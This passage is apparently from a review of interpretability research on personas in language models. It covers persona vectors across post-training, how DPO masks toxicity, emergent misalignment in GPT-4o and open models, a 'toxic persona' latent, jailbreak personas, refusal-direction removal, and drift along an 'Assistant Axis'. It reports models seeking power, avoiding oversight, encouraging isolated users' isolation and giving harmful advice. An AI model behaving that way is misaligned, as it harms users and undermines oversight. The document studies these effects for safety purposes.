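According to the paper, SFT suppresses only impoliteness, DPO causes most of the suppression of evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning adds little. "Suppression" here means that steering of a given strength raises the trait less than before. It doesn't mean that the model became less evil in ordinary use. The base model scored only about 1.5 out of 100 for evil without steering, so there was little room for it to improve.

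The account makes sense for SFT because nearly all SFT examples are polite and so directly contradict a rude character. Preference training was already the most likely source of pressure against harmful characters, and the results for evil support the account. Vectors from all 15 usable base checkpoints had a larger effect on evil after SFT than after DPO, averaging 11.6 points after SFT, 4.1 after DPO and 3.4 in the final model.

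The evidence for sycophancy is much weaker. The effect of the models' own vectors fell from 41.5 to 26.1 points at DPO, but vectors from 13 of the 15 base checkpoints had a slightly larger effect after DPO than after SFT. If DPO had made the model resist sycophancy in general, the base vectors should have weakened too. DPO may instead have changed which answers the model gave when told to be sycophantic, and so changed the vector that researchers extracted from those answers.

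The impoliteness result at SFT also looks like a problem with extraction. The SFT model's own vector had almost no effect (2.5 points), but the base model's vector raised impoliteness by 20.0 points in the same network, so the model could still be rude. After DPO, the model's own vector worked again, though DPO is unlikely to have taught rudeness. The simplest explanation is that the SFT model's answers gave a poor vector, or that the researchers used the wrong layer or too little steering strength for it.

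Moskvoretskii and colleagues also suggest that evil rises after SFT because the vector is easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. That could explain the figure for the SFT model's own vector, but not why the effect of the base model's vector rose from 16.5 to 24.0, because that vector was the same in both tests. The chat format and slightly stronger steering are more likely causes of that increase.

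DPO also halved the effect of the humor vectors, although developers have little reason to train a model not to joke. So DPO may make a model harder to steer in general, as well as suppressing harmful characters. Running the same test on a trait that developers want, such as honesty, would help to separate these two effects.

The finding about reinforcement learning probably applies least to the most capable current models. OLMo-3's final stage rewarded correct answers to checkable problems, which creates little pressure to change how the model responds to an "evil" vector. Frontier developers use far more reinforcement learning, on a wider range of tasks, and its effects can't be inferred from a 7-billion-parameter model that received only light reinforcement learning. The stage-by-stage results also come from OLMo-3 alone, since the Apertus replication covered only the base model and the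 finished assistant.

### Is it the same direction?

According to the paper, the same direction persists through every stage of alignment. One way to check this is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The earliest OLMo-3 vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training.

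A cosine of 0.3 is far more than chance, because two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But the early and late vectors are still about 73 degrees apart. A push of length one along the early vector moves the activation 0.3 along the late one and 0.95 in directions perpendicular to it, so some effect from an early vector doesn't show that the direction stayed the same. Directions changed most in early pre-training and much less later on, so persistence is more plausible for vectors from the finished base model.

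A single model can also have several different "evil" vectors. The researchers computed one from descriptions of Alex, one from dialogues in which he speaks, and one from stories. The cosine similarities between them were all below 0.5, yet each vector raised evil in the other two kinds of text. This suggests that a trait corresponds to a region or a set of related directions, and that a persona vector is one useful direction within it. The researchers also sorted the "evil" continuations by motive and found that the share showing sadism (harm done for pleasure) grew early in pre-training.

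The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that post-trained models still respond to directions the base model learned, and that these directions are related to the ones researchers find in the finished assistant. Lu and colleagues found a similar overlap in reverse when they steered base models with a direction taken from chat models. The persona selection model predicts this, but so would any theory in which post-training makes small changes to a large network.

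### How a behavior can stop while its representation stays

The best-known mechanism comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024). *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* studies toxic language, mostly swearing and insults, in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 that was never an assistant. Another version of the paper adds Llama 2 7B. The case shows how training can change what a model writes while leaving the parts that produced the original output almost untouched, though toxicity isn't a character.

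Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it activates, and a value vector v, which it adds to the residual stream when it does. If x is the residual stream, the neurons together add

σ(x·k₁)v₁ + σ(x·k₂)v₂ + σ(x·k₃)v₃ + …

where x·k is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and σ is a function that leaves positive inputs roughly as they are and turns negative ones into something close to zero. A neuron therefore has little effect unless the residual stream points at least partly along its key.

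Lee's team trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and found neurons whose value vectors pointed in the probe's direction. These vectors made swear words and insults more likely. The team then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations, one clean and one toxic. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

The toxic value vectors hardly changed, and every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. However, many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream, so it activated the toxic neurons less strongly. In an invented two-dimensional example, a toxic neuron has the key (1, 1) and the residual stream is (0.6, 0.2), so the neuron's input is 0.8 and it activates. If training shifts the stream by (−0.7, −0.3), the input becomes −0.2 and the neuron barely activates,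 although its key and value are the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the model could still produce toxic text by making a small edit to the trained model, without further training, which returned its toxicity to the original level.

Later work rejected part of this explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-3.1-8B. They set the toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model to their post-DPO activity levels. If quieter toxic neurons were the main cause of the drop in toxicity, this should have reproduced most of the drop, but it reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium and only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B.

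The rest came from small changes across nearly all the neurons. In each model, between 52% and 58% of them wrote less along the toxic direction after DPO, while the others wrote more. When Yang's team copied over the activity of only the neurons that wrote less, toxicity fell about as much as with DPO, or more. This is not very surprising, because they had selected roughly half the network for having changed in the direction that reduces toxicity. Still, the result shows that DPO doesn't work just by quieting a handful of toxic neurons.

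Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. The first claim fits the evidence, since the weights again barely changed. The second is more speculative, because a change spread over more than 200,000 neurons could be easy to disturb or hard to undo by damaging any one place.

A more recent paper makes a stronger claim. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO amounts to adding one steering vector, and that it teaches models how to behave but not what to believe. Their argument starts from how a model scores the next token. Each token y has a vector e, and its score is h·e, where h is the final activation. The total in the softmax is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

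log P(y₊) − log P(y₋) = h·(e₊ − e₋)

Training can make a model prefer the token y₊ over y₋ by moving h along the difference between their vectors. This is true of every model with a softmax, however it was trained, so it can't show that DPO in particular is shallow. Each pair of tokens also has its own difference vector. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on a newer steering method, restates the result and notes that for whole answers it holds exactly only where the two answers first differ.

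Their experiment is more persuasive. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they compared the final-layer activations before and after DPO on new prompts. The shift was nearly the same for every prompt, with a cosine similarity to the average shift well above 0.9. Adding a vector of this kind to the original model's activations made its answers more like the trained model's, and subtracting the average shift from the trained model's activations almost restored the original behavior. This is compatible with Yang's result, because thousands of small changes in neurons can add up to one shift in the residual stream. However, the experiment did not measure belief, and it covered only one family of models and the last layer, just before the model outputs a word. Persona vectors usually act in the middle of the network.

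### Does post-training only change the volume?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". The DPO studies suggest that post-training could do this by shifting the residual stream away from a character, so that the same push along the persona vector no longer brings it as close to that character.

In Bigelow's formula, steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a character, so the same push can change the probability less when the starting log odds are lower. Suppose the log odds of an evil answer are −4 after SFT and a push adds 5. The probability of an evil answer then rises from 2% to 73%. If DPO lowers the starting log odds to −5.5, the same push raises the probability from 0.4% to 38%. The effect roughly halves, as it did for the base model's "evil" vector at DPO, even though the vector still adds 5 to the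 log odds. A slightly stronger push would make up the difference.

DPO could also produce the same 38% rate of evil answers by leaving the starting point at −4 and making the network respond less to the vector, so that the push adds only 3.5. Either change would make evil answers less frequent under steering, but only the second weakens the connection between the direction and the behavior. To tell them apart, researchers would have to steer each stage at several strengths and compare the curves. The transfer results for OLMo-3 use only one strength per trait.

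The metaphor also leaves out anything that post-training builds or rearranges. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared directions for truthfulness and refusal in base and post-trained models. The truthfulness results fit the metaphor. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's truthfulness direction could switch the post-trained model's answers between "true" and "false" about as well as the post-trained model's own direction could, on all six sets of statements they tested.

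The base model's refusal direction had little effect on refusals after post-training. The post-trained Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. That fell to 1% when Du's team removed the model's own refusal direction from its activations, but only to 95% when they removed the base model's direction instead. Removing the SFT version's direction lowered it to 36%, so much of the change had already happened by the end of SFT. The base model did refuse some harmful requests (21%), but post-training seems to have given the assistant a largely different refusal direction. An assistant could therefore keep the base model's "evil" direction at nearly full strength and still refuse a harmful request, because refusal depends on a direction that post-training changed.

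## What do sparse autoencoder features show about villains in aligned models?

The persona vectors that steered OLMo-3 came from traits the researchers had chosen in advance. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can instead compare a model that has turned bad with its earlier version and see which directions have become more active. OpenAI researchers did this with GPT-4o in 2025 and found a latent that can make the ordinary, well-behaved model talk like a villain.

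### Emergent misalignment

The models that had turned bad were based on a discovery Jan Betley and colleagues made earlier that year. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued for enslaving humans. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

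Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers didn't. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives an example in which a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas. GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables. A version trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

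In this study, each model answered 44 open-ended questions, and its misalignment score is the percentage of answers that a grader model classified as malicious, illegal or unethical. GPT-4o scored 0%. Versions trained on wrong answers about math, science, health or cars scored between 56% and 71%, and the version trained on insecure code scored 20%.

Emergent misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy persona" or as "AntiGPT". Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for each answer, which is much less information than example answers provide. They suggest that the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

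### From 2.1 million latents to ten

They looked for that representation in GPT-4o in five steps.

1. They trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pre-training text. The SAE had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 were active on any one token.
2. They ran the 44 questions through the post-trained GPT-4o and through nine versions fine-tuned on bad data, and averaged each latent's activity over the tokens. They then ranked the latents by how much fine-tuning had increased this average. Latent #10, for example, had the tenth-largest increase.
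3. They took the top 1,000 and steered the original GPT-4o with each in turn, using a push 0.4 times the size of a typical activation.
4. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest one at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They selected the ten latents with the strongest effect, and checked that subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.
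5. They worked out what each of the ten represents, mainly by reading the web pages and chat logs on which it was most active.

The 10% limit matters because any model becomes incoherent when steered hard enough, and some incoherent text sounds sinister. The scores below come from the strongest steering that stayed within the limit for each latent, so steering strength varies between latents.

An SAE trained on pre-training text necessarily finds pre-training concepts. If fine-tuning had created a new villain representation, the SAE would have had no latent for it, and the change would have appeared as a mixture of existing latents or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The ranking in the second step therefore can't show that fine-tuning only strengthens existing representations. Wang's team expected the models' representations to stay similar because the fine-tuning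 was brief. For longer training, they suggest crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that learns directions from two models together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies the question with experiments on whole subspaces of fine-tuned models.

The objection is much weaker against the third step. The steered model in that step was the ordinary GPT-4o, which had not been trained on bad advice. If adding a latent makes this aligned model malicious, the model already responded to that direction, whatever text the SAE learned it from.

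### The toxic persona latent

Latent #10 had the largest effect, raising GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0% to 57%. Three latents related to sarcasm came next, at 43%, 38% and 23%, followed by a latent for descriptions of "what not to do" at 15%. The other five scored between 6% and 9%. The steep drop serves as a control, showing that steering GPT-4o with most latents from the same list of 1,000 does little to make it malicious.

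On web text, latent #10 is most active on quotations from unpleasant people. OpenAI gives three examples: German airmen laughing about the crowd they had fired on, a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction who plans to trap Harry into marriage, and a man boasting of a foolproof system for seducing women. In chat logs, it is most active on jailbreaks and on passages that users have flagged as offensive. Wang and colleagues compared 15,000 jailbreak prompts with 15,000 ordinary ones. Some jailbreaks give the model a transgressive persona. The latent's peak activity distinguished these from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks, such as those that present a harmful request as historical research, with an AUROC of 0.93.

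Wang's team named the latent "toxic persona" because it is so consistently tied to characters, and they interpret it as a simulated character, not a single trait. The comparison with other jailbreaks supports this interpretation. But the airmen, the schemer and the seducer don't have much in common as people, and "callous talk" would describe all three about as well.

Latent #10 is active when GPT-4o reads a villain's words, and adding it makes the model speak like a villain. When researchers added it, most of the answers were malicious ones in the assistant's own turn, and at most 10% were incoherent. If GPT-4o used the latent only to recognize or describe villains, adding it should have produced stories about villains, or nonsense. The result is therefore good evidence that the latent can support villainous behavior after an edit. However, because the same latent serves both roles, its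 presence in an aligned model is less informative. A latent that helps GPT-4o recognize toxic speech would still be useful even if post-training had completely stopped the model from being toxic.

### A comically evil character

Wang's team steered GPT-4o with latent #10 and prompted it to make one wish. Its response was a wish for unlimited control over the lives of all people. When prompted to design a religion, it produced one that included fear and ritual sacrifice. The team describe the style as that of a "comically evil character". A model trained on many comic books could write this without any hidden tendency to harm people, so the steering result may show only that GPT-4o can portray a familiar type of villain.

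The researchers also tested a wider range of bad behavior. The table compares the toxic persona latent with the weakest of the ten latents, which relates to first-person narrative, and with a model fine-tuned on obviously wrong health advice. All figures are percentages.

| Behavior | GPT-4o | Steered with toxic persona | Steered with first-person narrative | Fine-tuned on wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
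| Overall misalignment | 0 | 57 | 6 | 60 |
| Seeking power | 0 | 68 | 6 | 67 |
| Recommending illegal acts | 0 | 54 | 18 | 96 |
| Harming vulnerable users | 1 | 34 | 17 | 88 |
| Writing insecure code | 8 | 36 | 32 | 72 |
| Avoiding oversight | 1 | 31 | 35 | 17 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 0 | 5 | 84 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 10 | 11 | 11 | 64 |
| Satirical or absurd answers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

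Steering with the toxic persona latent seems to have a specific effect on seeking power, recommending crimes and, to a lesser extent, harming vulnerable users. It also increased insecure code and avoidance of oversight, but the first-person narrative latent had almost the same effect on both. Those increases may therefore be side effects of steering, rather than evidence that the toxic persona latent brings out a whole character with habits beyond villainous speeches.

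The zeros and near-zeros fit the caricature objection. An adviser who really wanted to hurt people would probably lie about facts and help with harmful requests, but the steered GPT-4o made no factual errors and complied with harmful requests about as rarely as the normal model. It announced bad intentions much more than it acted on them. The low rate of satirical answers doesn't count against the objection, because the grader was instructed, for the main score, not to call a harmful answer satirical even if it seemed to be a joke.

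The result is still not trivial, because the model played a villain when it answered users, and some of its suggestions would be dangerous if followed. But the evidence supports a stock villain whose malice is obvious, and only weakly supports one who conceals it. To show a concealed villain, researchers would need to see a steered model give plausible advice with a harmful flaw in it, and hide the flaw when questioned.

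Part of the exaggeration may come from the method. OpenAI calls steering with a single vector a "blunt instrument" and notes that fine-tuning can change a model more subtly. The models trained on subtly wrong advice gave absurd answers no more than 3% of the time, but were at least as misaligned as the model steered with latent #10. However, they had seen thousands of examples of how to be subtly wrong. The pattern of bad behavior in the fine-tuned models also didn't match the pattern from any one latent, so emergent misalignment in GPT-4o involves more than activating the toxic persona.

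*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to simulate different characters and keep them consistent. Four large models, including GPT-4o, answered a questionnaire about moral values before and after training on insecure code. After training, their answers without an assigned character shifted toward the top of the scale and looked unlike those the original models gave when told to play toxic characters. If that is typical, a known villain type describes the steered GPT-4o better than the fine-tuned one.

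### Why bad advice activates the latent, and how quickly it fades

Training on bad car advice activates a latent for toxic characters. Wang and colleagues tested whether this latent helps the model predict such advice. They steered the original GPT-4o with it and measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the training answers a higher probability. Steering lowered the loss on every set of wrong advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. Making the latent more active is therefore one of the small changes by which training can lower the loss on wrong advice. Under the persona selection model, training on wrong advice would count as evidence for a character who gives it, and GPT-4o would also take on that character's other habits.

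The increase in latent #10 perfectly separated the models trained on wrong answers from those trained on correct ones. In mixtures of good and bad data, the latent became more active when only 5% of the data were wrong, in some cases before villainous answers appeared. We would expect this if a little bad data raises the odds of a very unlikely character. For instance, a rise in the log odds from −9 to −6 increases the probability of a villainous answer from about 0.01% to 0.25%, which a test with 44 questions could easily miss. Alternatively, the latent might have become more active simply because the model had learned to recognize bad advice. An alarm based on the latent would be useful in either case, but only the first explanation implies that the model had become more likely to answer as the villain.

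Undoing the change was just as easy. The researchers fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code, which had scored 17.7% on misalignment, on secure code. After 30 training steps, or 120 examples, it scored 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5% after 35 steps, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

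However, the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona latent fell but stayed above its original level. Wang's team suggest that training on the original topic does more to reverse the bad fine-tuning, while training on another topic mainly suppresses its spread. A model with a misalignment score near zero can therefore still have a bad character that is easier to bring back than it was in the original GPT-4o. Nobody tested this by comparing how many bad examples it takes to make each repaired model misaligned again.

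Safety training gave GPT-4o little protection against this kind of fine-tuning. Wang's team repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal one. Safety training did seem to help with reinforcement learning, where the version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned.

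### The latent that falls

Bad advice also made some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell the most. Many relate to giving answers or advice, and the one with the largest drop, called latent #-1, seems to represent the assistant itself. On web pages, it is most active on clear explanatory writing whose tone reminded the author of ChatGPT. In a chat, its activity peaks on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is the most active of all 2.1 million latents.

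Adding latent #-1 to the misaligned models brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%. The other latents that restored good behavior all made the models less coherent. OpenAI suggests that taking on a new character generally involves suppressing the default one, though the evidence covers only misaligned characters.

Many of the latents that best restored good behavior did little to make the original GPT-4o misbehave when the researchers subtracted them. Subtracting latent #-1 made the model's answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical". This is evidence against the idea that the assistant is a mask with a villain behind it, because weakening the assistant should then reveal the villain. In this experiment, making GPT-4o malicious also required pushing it toward malice. But subtracting one latent may leave most of the assistant in place, so this result doesn't rule out a hidden villain.

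### Which latents cause the bad answers?

The comparison that led to latent #10 starts with the latents that changed most, and those needn't be the ones that cause the bad behavior. It also needs a good version of the model to compare with. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, developed a method that avoids both problems. They took a model trained on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, in which it had answered the same prompt once well and once badly. For each latent and each answer, they estimated

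attribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation on the prompt, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient, g, measures how the loss on the answer changes when the activation changes. Suppose the activation's projection onto d is 3 for this prompt and 1 on average, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.5. The attribution is then −(−0.5) × (3 − 1) = 1. Returning the latent to its average would raise the loss by about 1, making the bad answer about 2.7 times less likely. The method then subtracts the attribution for the good answer, so a latent that favors both answers equally scores zero.

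A latent at its average level also scores zero, even if steering with it would have a large effect. Attribution therefore finds directions that are both active and causal, while steering alone can reveal a direction that the model never uses in normal conversation. The formula is an approximation, and it works badly when the effect of each extra unit of activation depends on how active the latent already is.

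Choosing the 100 latents with the highest attribution found more that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than choosing the 100 whose activity had changed most. The strongest of them added 53 percentage points to the misalignment score of an aligned model. It is most active on angry political argument and promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", so it doesn't seem to represent a villain. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. It was also the top latent in a second study, of a model that agreed too readily with users' beliefs, where steering with it increased this agreement by 40 points.

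An inflammatory writing style and a flattering assistant are hard to see as one character. The result suggests that a change in tone, as well as a change of character, can make a model broadly misaligned, and that researchers shouldn't assume a latent represents a villain just because it makes the model say villainous things.

### Villains in four open models

The SAE results from Wang's team and the two follow-up studies all come from OpenAI's models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the work on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, using publicly available SAEs. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, each model gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time. The latents that became more active included ones for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and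 role-play, while latents for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active.

The researchers then chose 126 latents across the four models, mostly because their labels sounded sinister, and steered aligned models with them. The most effective latent in Gemma 3 27B, labeled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad fine-tuning. The most effective latents in the other models reached 35% (Gemma 2), 25% (Llama) and 16% (Qwen), all with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The steered Gemma 3 called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, but sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical. These disclaimers fit the caricature reading well, since a character who meant harm would have no reason to add them.

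As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 latents picked at random from those that had changed most. On average, a random latent made at most 0.2% of answers misaligned, compared with 2% to 5% for the deliberately selected ones. They report these figures only for Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, not for the model with the most striking result.

Only 25 of the 126 chosen latents made a model misaligned at all. Many of the others had labels related to manipulation, deception or cruelty, so a latent can apparently be active on villainous text without being able to make the model act like a villain. Latent #10 didn't show this gap between knowledge and performance. The evidence for the gap is only suggestive, because some labels were probably wrong, and a character may depend on several latents that each have little effect alone.

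To find out what kind of text these latents come from, Vetter's team measured how active each one was on a million web pages, which stood in for the models' undisclosed training data. The latents that caused misalignment were most active on descriptions of dark fictional characters, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic or cynical opinion pieces. The jailbreak persona latent in Gemma 3 had the clearest link to fictional villains.

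The researchers tested whether training on more of this text would bring out a villain already present in the model. They turned the pages into answers to suitable questions, leaving most of the human wording unchanged, and fine-tuned three of the models on them. No more than 5% of answers were misaligned, and where that rate was highest, 32% of answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training on these made up to 10% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned while the model stayed coherent. The same procedure with randomly chosen pages gave 4%, so the villainous content mattered as well as the format.

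Vetter's team suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pre-training to the role of the assistant, and that the model-written answers point to that character more efficiently than web pages do. On that reading, a villainous reply to a user is evidence about the assistant's character, whereas a page about a villain adds to the model's general knowledge. But human text may have failed to corrupt the models because training on it made them incoherent first. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data made GPT-4o incoherent and barely activated the toxic persona latent, and that having GPT-4o lightly reword the data reduced the incoherence. Training on villainous answers that people had written in the style of an assistant would help distinguish the two explanations.

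## How close does the trained assistant stay to the model's other characters?

The villains in GPT-4o and the open models appeared after researchers changed the models' activations or weights. Ordinary conversations can also move an assistant toward other characters, though usually not toward villains. Lu and colleagues studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B by mapping the assistant's position among their 275 roles, which include *consultant*, *ghost* and *demon*.

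### A map of 275 roles

For each role, the researchers averaged a model's middle-layer activations over its answers to 240 questions to get a point in activation space. Many roles have two points, one for answers in which the model fully played the role and one for answers in which it still called itself an AI. Each model ended up with 377 to 463 points.

They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points differ most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Just 4 of these components accounted for 70% of the variance among Gemma's points, compared with 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. These are small numbers for activations with thousands of dimensions, so a few components capture most of what distinguishes one role from another, at least on average. But averaging can hide differences that matter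 for safety. For example, an adviser who lies in one of every fifty answers would have almost the same average as an honest one.

The first component was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The researchers placed the default assistant on this scale using its activations when it answered the same questions without a role. With each component scaled so that the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end of the first. It was unusual only on that component, and on each of the next nine it was at least 0.27 from either end.

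The assistant's activations weren't used to compute the components, so PCA didn't force the assistant to the end of the scale. However, at least 188 of Qwen's roles had a second point from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. The first component may therefore partly measure whether the model calls itself an AI, as well as how much a role resembles a consultant.

For their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction close to the first component. They subtracted the average of all the fully played roles from the average for the default assistant, and called the result the Assistant Axis. A projection onto it measures how far the model is from its usual character, but not which other character it is closest to.

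### Is the map older than the assistant?

To find out whether this structure predates post-training, the researchers ran the answers that Gemma's chat version had written in its roles through the base model and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the default assistant was again at one end of the first component.

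The vectors for each role matched even more closely, with cosine similarities above 0.99. However, these similarities are weaker evidence than the match between components, because a model's average activations tend to be similar whatever the text is about. The researchers subtracted the overall average before computing the components.

The base model only read this text, which the chat model had written as a ghost or a consultant. The comparison therefore shows how the base model represents these roles while reading, but it doesn't show that the model would use the same directions to write in them.

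Lu and colleagues partly filled this gap by steering the base models. They took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions as those models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered toward the assistant end, the base models more often wrote as therapists and consultants and more often described themselves as friendly or kind. They mentioned a religious purpose less often. The axis affected both what the models recognized and which characters they wrote as.

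That supports the idea that the assistant inherits much from helpful people in the pre-training text. For disfavored characters, the base-model vectors that still steered OLMo-3 after post-training are better evidence.

### Moving away from the assistant

The researchers next had the chat models play 50 roles close to the assistant end, such as *lawyer* and *debugger*, while steering the models away from that end. The models normally still called themselves AIs when playing these roles. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked for its name, it gave its own. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma more often invented nonhuman ones. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

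None of these characters is malicious. Subtracting the assistant latent from GPT-4o similarly produced whimsical answers, so weakening the assistant didn't reveal a malicious character in either study.

A prompt that describes a harmful character makes models much more likely to give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of such a prompt and a harmful question, and the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same kind of question without the character prompt. Steering the models toward the assistant made harmful answers considerably rarer, mostly because the models gave harmless advice instead. Steering them away from it made harmful answers only slightly more common, perhaps because they were already so common.

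Harmful characters therefore seem to have support when prompted, the third of the four grades, in all three models. But the judge scored each answer for harm without checking whether the model stayed in character, so some of these answers may have come from an overly compliant assistant rather than a harmful character.

### Drift in ordinary conversations

An assistant can also move away from its usual character when nobody is attacking it. Researchers had another AI model play users who wanted help with coding or writing, emotional support, or a philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, up to 15 turns long, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The assistants stayed close to their usual position when they were coding or writing. In the emotional support and philosophical conversations, all three assistants moved steadily away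 from it, which the researchers call persona drift.

Some of the drifting assistants behaved badly. Qwen's assistant promised a lonely user that it would always be there and supported the user's decision to stop talking to anyone else. In another conversation, Llama's assistant endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. A companion who encourages isolation is a disfavored character, though not a comic-book villain. No one asked for this character, which makes its appearance the strongest grade of support, although the users were simulated.

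Lu and colleagues conclude that an assistant's position on the axis depends mostly on the message it has just received. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. The data therefore only partly fit the idea of drift as a slow slide that continues by itself. Much of the drift may come from users whose messages become more emotional or more insistent, partly in response to what the model has told them.

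Practical questions can return a model to its assistant character. In one conversation, an opening prompt made Qwen play a criminal who traded in confidential information. Qwen began far from the assistant end, but returned to its normal range after several requests for explanations and ordinary advice. It had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but when the researchers reran the next one many times, Qwen refused in about half the cases.

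To test whether distance from the assistant predicts harm, the researchers combined the 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 different harmful questions. The distance of the model's first answer from the assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn at between 0.39 and 0.52, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Openings near the assistant very rarely led to harm. For openings far from the assistant, the result depended on the character. *Angel* and *demon* were about equally far away, but *demon* led to more harmful answers.

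The axis could therefore help with monitoring, since a position near the assistant end was a fairly reliable sign of safe behavior in this test. A position far from that end should prompt a closer look, but it can't identify a disfavored character. These openings also explicitly assigned a role, so the correlation may not hold for a model that drifts without being assigned one.

### Holding the assistant in place

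If leaving the assistant's usual range makes harm more likely, keeping the model within that range should help. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which changes the activation h according to the rule

h → h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection h·v is 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. Ordinary steering would change the activation in both cases. The researchers set τ close to the assistant's typical value and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

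Capping reduced harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the worrying conversations with capping, the models suggested that isolated users seek contact with other people, and Llama recognized a user's messages as signs of serious distress.

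The 60% reduction is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and the value of τ by comparing results on the same attacks and benchmarks. Even with that reduction, an attack that used to work 65% to 89% of the time would still work about 26% to 35% of the time. A model can evidently give harmful answers while its position on the axis looks normal. The harmful character may differ from the assistant in other directions, or the assistant itself may be willing to comply.

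All three were open models well below the frontier, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Lu and colleagues also expect a single direction to miss part of what makes up the assistant, some of which may be in the weights and never show up clearly in the activations.

### Separate characters or shared parts?

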